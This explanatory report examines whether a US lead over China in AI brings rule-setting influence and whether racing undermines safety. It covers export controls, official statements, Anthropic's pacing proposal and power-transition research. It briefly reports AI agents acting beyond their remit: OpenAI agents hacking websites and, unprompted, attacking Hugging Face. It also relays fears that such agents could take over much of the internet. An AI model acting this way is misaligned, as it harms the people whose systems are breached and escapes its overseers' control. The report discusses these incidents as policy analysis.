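# Great-power rivalry and AI leadership: whether staying ahead helps a country set the rules, and what racing does to safety

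## What the argument about AI leadership claims

On November 19, 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, US President Donald Trump said the United States led the world in "superintelligence", his word for artificial intelligence (AI), and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping told him the same day that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

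Great-power rivalry over AI is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable AI systems. American officials and the heads of AI companies argue that the leading country will shape the world's rules for AI, and that China's rise makes AI harder to govern. Critics respond that racing to stay ahead reduces safety.

People on both sides of this dispute often treat three claims as one. The influence claim is that a lead in AI gives a country more say over international rules. (A lead is how far one country's AI is ahead of another's, usually measured by how many months later the other country reaches the same level of ability.) The near-peer claim is that AI becomes more dangerous, or harder to govern, when a second state comes close enough to the leader to challenge it or catch up. The racing claim is that trying to keep or close a lead makes AI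 less safe.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Someone could share that concern and still hold any view on whether a lead brings better rules or how the race affects safety.

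### Models, chips and kinds of rules

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training. A company feeds it vast amounts of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. A country could have the best model and still trail in how widely its factories, hospitals or armed forces use AI.

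Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users both take an enormous amount of arithmetic, which advanced AI chips perform. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more people. Chips are also easier for governments to control than finished models. A model is a file that can be copied by anyone who obtains it, whereas very few companies can make the best chips, and each chip has to be physically moved across a border. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad, therefore concentrate on chips and the machines that make them.

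American export controls on AI chips have left a gap, because a company can use a chip without owning it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. An American rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not explicitly mention rented computing. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not address the gap until November 2026, when it announced a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name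 for AI in general.) An estimate of Chinese computing power that counts only chips inside China leaves out any that Chinese companies rented elsewhere.

Distillation is another way around a shortage of chips. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and picks up some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. The American government accuses China of copying this way, and China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

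The word "rules" covers several things that work differently. A norm is a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Trump's first term, recounts that in 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that governments should not sponsor hacking for commercial gain, and that the G-20 group of large economies then embraced a similar understanding. No court could enforce this norm, and the paper adds that reports later suggested China had resumed the practice.

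A technical standard is an agreed specification that products follow. Sometimes a formal body sets it, and sometimes a supplier becomes so dominant that everyone else builds products to fit. Standards can be worth a lot of money. *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules*, a 2019 Axios article, gives the example of Qualcomm, an American chip company that earns royalties on its wireless patents. The article also points out that a standard can define words like "fairness" for an AI system, which is a political decision even when it is made in a technical document.

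A treaty is a written agreement that binds its member states under international law. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses inspectors to check compliance. Governments must consent to a treaty, but a standard can spread through the market without their consent, so a lead in AI could matter a great deal for standards and very little for treaties.

Domestic law can also set rules for companies abroad. The November 2026 chip rule places duties on companies that hold American-controlled hardware after export, including data center operators outside the United States, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The American government could set those terms without a treaty because the world's data centers want chips that fall under American law.

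### The rivalry since 2017

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national AI plan that aimed to catch up by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become a global leader by 2030. Brookings traces part of the urgency to the previous year, when a Google system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before an audience of more than 280 million, most of them Chinese. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's leading reasoning model on several tests at a much lower price. By that November the Chinese government had taken up DeepSeek's models to pursue what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for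 global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump and Xi met three times in the first eleven months of 2026, first in Beijing on May 14 and then in Washington on September 24, where they launched a government dialogue on AI (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). The third meeting was in Shenzhen, and a fourth was expected in Miami in December, according to The Business Times' *Trump lands in China for historic three-way meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). The new American rule on rented computing took effect on the day of the Shenzhen talks (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

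### What would count for and against each claim

A lead in AI could give a country influence in several ways. If most of the world's developers build on its models, its companies' specifications may become the standard by default. Other governments may accept conditions in return for access to its technology. The engineers who know the systems best may also write the first draft of the rules, a form of agenda-setting that decides which questions negotiators take up and which text they start from.

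Good evidence for the influence claim would be a rule that moved toward the leader's position on a point where other countries disagreed, and preferably moved back when the lead shrank. The United States leads in AI and often gets its way, but it also has the largest economy, many allies and long experience running international institutions, any of which might explain its influence instead.

An early case fits badly with the simple version of the argument. In 2018 the Chinese government published a detailed report on AI standards and, a few months later, hosted the first major international meeting on the subject. Axios reports that the Chinese delegation won good positions on planning groups and helped shape their agendas. Yet Brookings judged around the same time that China's plan to overtake the United States was more ambition than achievement. So China got involved early and gained some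 say over the agenda while it was still behind, though that may not have given it much influence over the finished standards.

A country can have a say in the rules by writing them or by stopping others from writing them. When Xi promoted a world AI organization in November 2025, the American government had already rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. If that refusal keeps a binding regime from forming, it is a kind of influence that a researcher who counts only adopted texts will miss.

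The near-peer claim also has two parts, one about danger and one about governance. On danger, a Brookings paper describes a security dilemma between the two countries, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and push it to respond. The paper argues that as AI enters weapons, each government may take control of its country's research and hide more of it, and a clash could escalate faster than people can follow. On governance, a rule that a lone leader might have imposed now needs a second government's consent, and each government can cite the other's refusal as a reason for its own.

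But a near-peer can also make agreement more worthwhile. A state far behind has little to offer in a bargain over frontier AI, while an agreement between two states far ahead of everyone else could cover much of the field. When Brookings wrote, about half of the roughly 4,500 companies involved in AI operated in the United States and a third in China. Both governments also have reason to fear attacks on infrastructure and amateurs using AI to help build biological weapons.

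The ideal test of the near-peer claim would compare periods when the gap was wide with periods when it was narrow, holding the technology constant. That comparison can't be made cleanly because AI grows more capable every year, so the dangers would probably rise even if one country had no rivals. It is also unclear whether the trouble comes from having a close rival or from the particular government that is close. American worries about exported surveillance technology concern how China's rulers use AI, and they would not apply to an ally with equally good models. If those worries account for most of the concern, the near-peer claim is mainly about China rather than near-peers in general.

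The racing claim is that a developer who fears a rival will test less or release sooner, because the rival may pull ahead during the time spent on testing. Records of a company or government cutting a safety step and giving the rival as its reason would support this claim, as would test periods that shrank whenever a competitor came close. Safety effort that stayed the same however near the competitor was, or that rose with competition, would count against it. Effort might rise, for instance, because customers and generals do not want systems that fail.

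Accidents alone don't show that racing makes AI less safe. Daily Sabah mentions that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other companies reported similar incidents. These incidents show that the systems can do harm, but to blame racing, one would have to show that a slower developer would have caught the fault. To blame the race with China in particular, one would also have to separate its effects from those of the race among American companies, which would continue without Chinese competition.

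### How the claims interact

If the influence claim and the racing claim are both true, a government that races for more say over the rules gives up some safety to get it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more say another month of lead brings and how much risk the hurry adds. If only the racing claim is true, the country takes on the risk without gaining any extra say, and anyone who still wants the lead has to defend it on other grounds, such as military security.

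One possible way out is for the leader to use some of its lead for caution. Let *L* be the lead in months and *s* the months the leader uses for extra tests and safeguards while the rival continues at its old speed. The leader stays ahead as long as *s* is smaller than *L*, and its remaining lead is *L* − *s* months. A four-month delay would reduce a twelve-month lead to eight months, but would put a country with a three-month lead one month behind. This connects the near-peer claim to the other two, because *L* shrinks as the rival catches up, and a delay that would once have left the leader ahead no longer does.

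However, if a country's influence grows with the size of its lead, spending four months of a twelve-month lead on testing also reduces its influence. This conflict goes away only if influence depends on something that a delay does not reduce, such as control over the supply of chips, or if both countries slow down together. Deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up is called pacing. If both countries delay by four months, the lead is still twelve months.

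If the rival later releases a comparable system without safeguards, the leader's careful testing will have made only its own model safer. The leader's influence could help if it were used to persuade others to adopt the safeguards. A leader that uses its influence to keep rules from forming gives up that benefit, however large its lead. A leader with months to spare may also choose not to use them for testing.

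A government can also lengthen *L* by slowing the rival down, and one argument for chip controls is that they do this without anyone at home having to cut a test short. Whether they work depends on how the rival responds. The Business Times reports that China threatened to retaliate over the limits on rented computing. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips that the American company Nvidia may still sell them, because they were building their own, though he thought they were "many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the gap, the controls may leave room for caution. If the controls mainly hasten a separate Chinese chip industry, the United States gets a longer lead now but ends up with a shorter one and less leverage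 over Chinese computing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Leaders' statements are evidence of what governments want others to believe, and they change with the audience. Trump rejected global regulation before his talks with Xi but afterwards said both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Studies of rising powers can reveal patterns across many rivalries, but they are mostly about war, and there are few great-power cases. Histories of earlier technologies can show who drafted a rule and who gave way, but applying them to AI requires a judgment that radio or nuclear weapons resemble it in the respect that matters. Measurements of the gap compare two countries' models on particular tests, but they don't measure what a country gains from being ahead. The diplomatic record contains proposals,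 votes and signatures, but much is missing. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, yet VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A mathematical model can establish that racing lowers safety under certain assumptions, but researchers still have to find out whether those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with volunteers who have little at stake, and surveys record what people say they believe or would do. The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct evidence on the racing claim, but investors, domestic competitors and technical surprises influence them at the same time as China does, and the companies themselves write much of the record.

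## What American and Chinese leaders say a lead is for

American officials have wanted a lead over China in AI for years, but they have disagreed about its size and purpose. The Biden administration wanted a lead partly so that the United States could write international rules. Trump wants to keep the lead but refuses most international rules. Chinese leaders object to any one country having that much influence over the rules, although their own government also tries to shape AI standards. All of these speakers benefit if others believe them, and some also run companies.

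### American officials since 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four companies sell computing services to the American government. The commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI or to defend itself against attacks that used AI. They wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, where each generation is a step toward smaller and denser circuits. They also wanted democracies to work together on norms and technical standards for AI.

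In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In basic technologies such as advanced chips, he said, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan was talking about chips rather than AI models, and he was also defending a policy in advance, since the Commerce Department imposed the controls of October 2022 three weeks later. Unlike a lead of two generations, the largest possible lead gives a government no point at which it can decide it has done enough and tell its rival so. It always has a reason for another restriction, which makes it hard to offer China an end to the controls in return for anything.

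The phrase has stayed in use since Biden left office. Tarun Chhabra (2025) used it in Senate testimony and extended it from AI to all the science and manufacturing that AI might transform. Chhabra worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

Biden tied the lead to international rules in a national security memorandum of October 2024. The three goals he set for his agencies were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build an international framework for governing it. He ordered the State Department to write a strategy for promoting AI norms abroad and claimed that the United States had long shaped how the world adopted new technologies. A memorandum is firmer evidence of a president's intentions than a speech because it contains orders to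 agencies. But this one could not commit the next president, who took office three months later.

Trump's officials titled their July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out. They argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem (its developers, suppliers and users) would set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. In the part on diplomacy and security, one of three, they proposed selling friendly countries everything they needed to run AI, from chips to finished applications, so that these countries would not buy from China. They expected American standards to spread mainly through such sales. They also complained that the United Nations and other international bodies were proposing burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies were using such bodies to shape standards for facial recognition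 and surveillance. They wanted the American government to oppose both.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the most specific claim about what the lead brings. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported his remarks to the Economic Club of New York in June 2026. Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above safety and job losses as a danger, and said that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". The history of the talks offers a rough check on this claim. The two governments had also held talks on AI in May 2024, when the United States had a comfortable lead, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. The gap then narrowed, and in 2026 the talks resumed with the two presidents involved. If China were talking because of the American lead, one would expect its interest to fall as the lead shrank. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman,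 Guo Jiakun, gave another explanation in May, which suits China because it makes the country an equal. He said the countries needed to work together because both were leading AI powers.

Bessent told the same audience that he was a point person on both AI policy and economic relations with China. If China negotiates because of the lead, protecting the lead also helps him as a negotiator. He sounded different on November 10, when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes contact between the countries. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he still expected the two governments to compete, but he also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed that they would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

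Trump has said less about what the lead is for. When he rejected calls to slow down in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", but did not say what the winner wins (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). That month he also agreed with Xi on the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reasons in Shenzhen were mostly economic. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he credited Americans with inventing the technology, praised the growth it was producing, and did not want to destroy its potential. He acknowledged that it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. The speech was partly a sales pitch, and A News noted that he also used it to promote American energy exports.

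### What the company heads want

In a *Washington Post* op-ed in July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented the future of AI as a choice between a democratic vision and an authoritarian one, and warned that the American lead might not last. He asked for better security at AI companies, far more investment in data centers and power, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Much of this would help any democracy that wanted to stay ahead, as well as OpenAI itself, which needs the data centers and power.

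In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how a lead could turn into influence. A coalition of democracies would first get ahead by protecting its chip supply, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would have less to gain from staying outside and might eventually take the same deal. The lead would only have to last long enough for other countries to join.

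Three months later, in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming administration to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and "the free world", partly through export controls. By January 2026 he was stressing that democracies had to outpace autocracies but also avoid a catastrophe on the way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

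Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contains the fullest version of the argument. It compares two imagined futures. In one, the American government closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies then have time to write rules, other countries adopt American AI, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore accepts all three claims, about influence, near-peers and racing, and its remedy for each is a larger American lead.

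Anthropic also claimed that talks with China on AI safety would go best while the United States held a large advantage. The paper gives no example of a past negotiation that went this way. A weaker party may have more reason to ask for talks but still refuse any deal that would keep it weak.

### Amodei's argument that the lead limits pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that, since about that summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and he feared that progress would outrun anyone's ability to control them. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for developers to share, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months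 a similar group could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

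China matters most in the second step. He argued that if only companies in democracies slow down, they can slow by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will pass them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons for fearing that result: Chinese developers would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

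A country that slows down while its rival does not will stay ahead only if the delay is shorter than its lead. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July Chhabra had put the American lead at six to nine months on average. The gap is hard to measure, but if American companies with a nine-month lead slowed by a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would end up three months ahead. On Anthropic's own estimate, then, democracies cannot get the extra time Amodei wants by slowing down on their own.

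Amodei had two ways to close the difference. The first was to make *L* larger. He urged governments to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote use, and prevent distillation, and he believed this could widen the lead over the next three to five years, according to Kumari. But he thought the dangerous period might begin within a year, so much of the extra lead could come after he most wanted to use it. The second was for China to slow down too. He thought the two sides might agree to ban certain dangerous uses, test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, or perhaps limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. A broad limit on the speed of development would be much harder to agree on, because whoever cheated could gain so much. Any agreement had to be easy to verify, or narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive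 military advantage.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never establishes what the lead is in. A country can have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and trained units needed to build and operate a fleet of drones that uses it. If so, *L* depends on what is being measured. American companies might be able to slow by a year without giving China any usable military advantage, or they might already be behind in something that matters more than models, such as manufacturing. Bauschard also asks why someone who fears that people will lose control of AI assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei's first reason partly answers this, since he expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, but his fear of military domination assumes that the machines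 will obey.

Anthropic has money at stake. Chhabra said that it was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week, and tighter chip controls would weaken the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. In the future Anthropic prefers, those companies do not compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. Anthropic has also confidentially filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A company near the front of the market may also lose less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. But outside evaluators with employee-like access could find and report things that a company about to sell shares would rather keep quiet. Amodei may still be right, but his advice on China also serves his company's interests, so his support for chip controls is weak evidence that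 they are wise.

### Five routes from a lead to influence

The speakers mean several different things when they expect a lead to bring influence, and they do not all rely on the same mechanism.

The Action Plan depends mostly on market adoption. If a foreign bank builds its services on an American model, it also adopts the supplier's formats, security practices and decisions about what the model will refuse to do. Once enough customers do this, a regulator can't require something different without breaking working systems. Altman relied on the same mechanism when he argued that exporting AI also exports the values behind it. An opinion writer in The Daily Wire likewise wants American models and computing to become the global standard.

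However, buyers do not always choose the most capable model. According to *Fortune* figures cited by Kumari, Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face the previous year, more than American ones. One company found that some Chinese models could handle about three quarters of engineering tasks at a fifth of the American price. Anthropic concedes the point in its less hopeful scenario, where China gains influence in poorer countries by selling data centers that run cheap models somewhat behind the best. Buyers may therefore choose the cheaper supplier over the leading country. A lead helps most with customers whose work is too difficult for the cheaper models.

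A country can also use access to its technology to bargain. Amodei's coalition of democracies and Anthropic's expectation of leverage over Beijing both depend on this, and the Biden administration's export controls gave Washington something to withhold. Threatening to withhold technology is less effective if the other side can do without it or make a threat of its own. China can do both to some degree. It has bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips, and NDTV reports that Xi used China's control of rare earths, minerals that go into missiles and drones, to make Trump retreat on tariffs.

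Using technology as a bargaining chip can also hurt its adoption, because customers who have watched a supplier cut someone off may want a second supplier. The Daily Wire writer criticizes Anthropic on these grounds, arguing that controls without a plan to sell American AI abroad would push other countries toward Chinese products. Both Amodei and Trump's officials favor one response, which is to sell to friends and refuse rivals. But countries that trade with both powers may not stay in either group. When the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government, American officials scrambled to make a counteroffer.

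Expertise is another possible source of influence. People who work with the most capable systems find problems first, and they can set the agenda and decide what counts as a proper test. Biden relied on this when he assigned a government institute to test frontier models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work in a similar way, since methods they developed inside American companies could become the obvious starting point for an international standard. Bessent's exchange of testing practices might let American experts explain their methods to Chinese officials, though he called it an exchange, not instruction. These experts need access to frontier systems, and a national lead gives them that only if the companies let them in.

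A country that gets a new capability first can also set a precedent in how it uses it. Biden's officials issued rules alongside the 2024 memorandum that kept humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped other governments would adopt similar limits. Anthropic gives the example of its model Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software weaknesses without human help. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security faults in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

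Being first clearly affected what those partners could repair. It will have set a precedent only if the next developer with a similar model chooses to follow Anthropic's example. If that developer instead publishes its own model for download, anyone can remove the safeguards, and Anthropic's careful release will have protected people only while its lead lasted.

Amodei relies most on slack, the room to slow down without being passed. Anthropic describes a lead of a year or two as breathing room in which democracies can set rules. Slack gives the leader time to work out safeguards that other countries might later copy or accept, but no hold over those countries. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, looked at a gap of six to nine months, the same range Chhabra gave, and concluded that "every month counts". Sacks thought those months were too few to risk, whereas Amodei wants to use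 some of them to slow down and also to lengthen the lead. A better measurement of the gap would not settle their disagreement, because they would also have to agree on how much a month of delay improves safety.

### Leading in order to write rules or to refuse them

Biden and Amodei want the lead so that democracies can write rules that other countries, possibly including China, will eventually accept. Trump, at least in his speeches, wants it so that nobody can impose rules on the United States. A government that wants to write rules has to join negotiations, concede some points and accept limits on itself. A government that only wants to refuse rules can stay away, and its absence weakens an agreement more if its companies make many of the most capable systems.

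Trump's officials want American specifications to become global standards, and he agreed to an incident channel with China. He seems to object mainly to international rules that could restrain American developers. Preserving the American lead doesn't fully justify this objection, because a slowdown that both countries kept to would not shorten the lead. Trump would need a further argument, for instance that China would cheat or that the lost growth would outweigh the added safety.

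Trump fears that a slowdown would give away the American lead, while a Chinese official could fear that it would make that lead permanent. Which of them is right depends on whether the slowdown applies to both countries and whether anyone can check that they are complying.

### China's case against a single leader

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in Beijing in October 2023, a year after the American chip controls. Its main principle is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Without naming the United States, the Chinese government used the initiative to oppose exclusive groups and any attempt to disrupt AI supply chains through technological monopolies or unilateral coercion. The government also wanted AI to stay under human control, supported testing according to risk, and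 favored discussing a new institution under the United Nations.

China's government expanded on this in an action plan that Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump's officials published theirs. The plan called for shared infrastructure, open-source models, help for developing countries, and technical standards agreed in established international bodies. Li warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies, and he proposed a global organization for AI cooperation.

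A year later Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) presented it as a public good for AI governance. In Shanghai that month, Xi also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said AI should not be one country's solo performance, The Daily Jagran reported. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems.

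Xi presented AI mostly as a source of growth in his two speeches in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xi (2026), in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, told business leaders that countries should form partnerships in science and innovation, and warned that those that close their doors fall behind. The next day Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, asked the region's leaders for an open innovation ecosystem, broad use of AI, and secure cross-border data flows. The new American chip rule came out the same week, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* noted, so his praise of openness was also a complaint about that rule.

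Xi's position serves China's interests about as well as Anthropic's position serves Anthropic's. An equal right to AI would mean ending the controls that keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Respect for every social system would protect the Communist Party from international norms against censorship and surveillance. Open models win foreign users for Chinese developers, although Anthropic claims some of them have begun to keep their best models to themselves. But a country that cannot afford its own frontier model might still gain from China's offer, as it might from an American one.

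China also seeks influence over rules, as its early work on AI standards showed. A later Brookings paper named norms and standards as one of four areas of technological competition and warned that China threatened to outpace the United States and its allies in setting standards. Xi's BRICS platform would work through market adoption, much as the American export plan does. With WAICO, he adds an organization that doesn't depend on a technical lead, where many governments without frontier models can meet and vote. If WAICO gains real authority, that will be evidence against the idea that the country with the best AI writes the rules.

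Chinese state media were suspicious of Amodei's September essay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*, which charged that he and the executives who supported him wanted to "blunt China's AI advance", win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. *China Daily* also compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times* saw an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance.

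Part of the charge is weak. Slowing American companies would not by itself hold China back, and would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. Amodei's third step also includes authoritarian governments. But *China Daily* is right about other parts of the plan. Amodei asked for measures to widen the lead while American companies slowed down, and those measures work by limiting what Chinese companies can buy, rent and copy. He also expects democracies to settle common standards among themselves, perhaps before China has a say. Whether these parts of the plan are fair depends on how much more dangerous one thinks AI would be in the Chinese government's hands than in the American government's, which Amodei and Xi will not agree on.

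The same newspaper acknowledged the dangers and wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Two Chinese government agencies, one for standards and the other for the internet, have also warned that AI may go beyond human control and needs monitoring. The obstacle to cooperation may be the terms on which the governments talk. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told reporters in an article carried by NDTV that dialogue on sensitive technology requires political trust first, and that China would like the United States to remove its export controls if it wants cooperation. Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because of the American lead, which the controls are meant to protect.

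## What studies of rising powers find about war and instability

Since the 1950s, political scientists have studied what happens when one great power catches up with another. Most of this research concerns war, so it is the closest thing to a test of the part of the near-peer claim about danger. The rivals in these studies competed with armies, factories and populations, so the results apply to AI only to the extent that AI shifts the balance between countries in a similar way.

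### Organski's theory and its first test

For centuries, many diplomats believed that an even balance of power kept the peace. Organski and Kugler explain the reasoning in *The War Ledger* (1980), though they reject it. In this view, every state wants as much power as it can get, and a state with a clear advantage will attack weaker ones. The weaker states therefore form alliances until neither side is strong enough to overwhelm the other. If this is right, a rival of nearly equal strength makes the world safer, because the danger comes from a state that nobody can match.

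The political scientist A. F. K. Organski had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *World Politics* (1958), which introduced power transition theory. According to this theory, war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state nears or passes the leading one. Organski pictured a pyramid of states, with one dominant state at the top and a few great powers just below it. The dominant state and its supporters run the international order and take most of its benefits. A country that grows strong later had no part in creating that order, and the states in charge rarely want to give it more than a small share of the benefits. It has to accept this while it is weak, but once it is nearly as strong as the leader, it may expect to win a better place by fighting.

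Organski also thought that a state's power came mostly from growth at home, through a large population, a productive economy and a government able to collect and use resources. Earlier balance-of-power writers had thought it came mainly from adding allies or splitting up enemies' alliances. In Organski's view, a country that industrialized could climb the pyramid within a few decades, whatever diplomats did.

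Organski thought a rising state that was content with the existing order had no reason to fight. His theory therefore only partly supports the near-peer claim. It implies that the danger comes from states that are both dissatisfied and close in capability. A satisfied ally with equally good AI should not be dangerous, and a hostile state far behind should not be very dangerous either.

Organski and his colleague Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the years from 1860 to 1975. They measured each country's power by its gross national product, the total value of what its people produced. They divided the years into periods of about two decades and compared pairs of great powers in each period. They counted a pair as roughly equal if the weaker state had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's power, and they recorded whether one was overtaking the other. They also separately examined the "contenders",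 the few strongest states that could plausibly fight over who ran the international system.

Contenders did not go to war with each other when they were clearly unequal, or when they were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other. When they were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, war broke out in about half of the ten cases.

Because there are only ten cases, reclassifying one would change the rate of war by ten percentage points. The cases are also not independent. Several pairs of great powers fought each other in the same two world wars, so a single decision in Berlin could add more than one war to the count.

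National product is also a rough measure of power, because a government may be unable to use much of what its people produce. Organski and Kugler built a separate measure of how well governments collected resources, which improved their predictions of who would win a war. Bauschard's objection to Amodei was based on the same gap between resources and usable power.

### Later statistical work

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to this test, so they repeated it with different data and a different procedure. They still found a link between overtaking and war, and they found it among all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the contenders. This makes it less likely that the result came from one way of measuring power, although both studies rely on the same world wars.

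Douglas Lemke found more cases by looking at smaller countries. He treated each region as having its own pyramid, with a locally dominant state and local challengers, and found that equality and dissatisfaction made war more likely there too, though more clearly in some regions than others. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) counted this as progress for the theory, but thought its supporters had not explained well when the wars start, who starts them, and how a change in power leads to a decision to fight.

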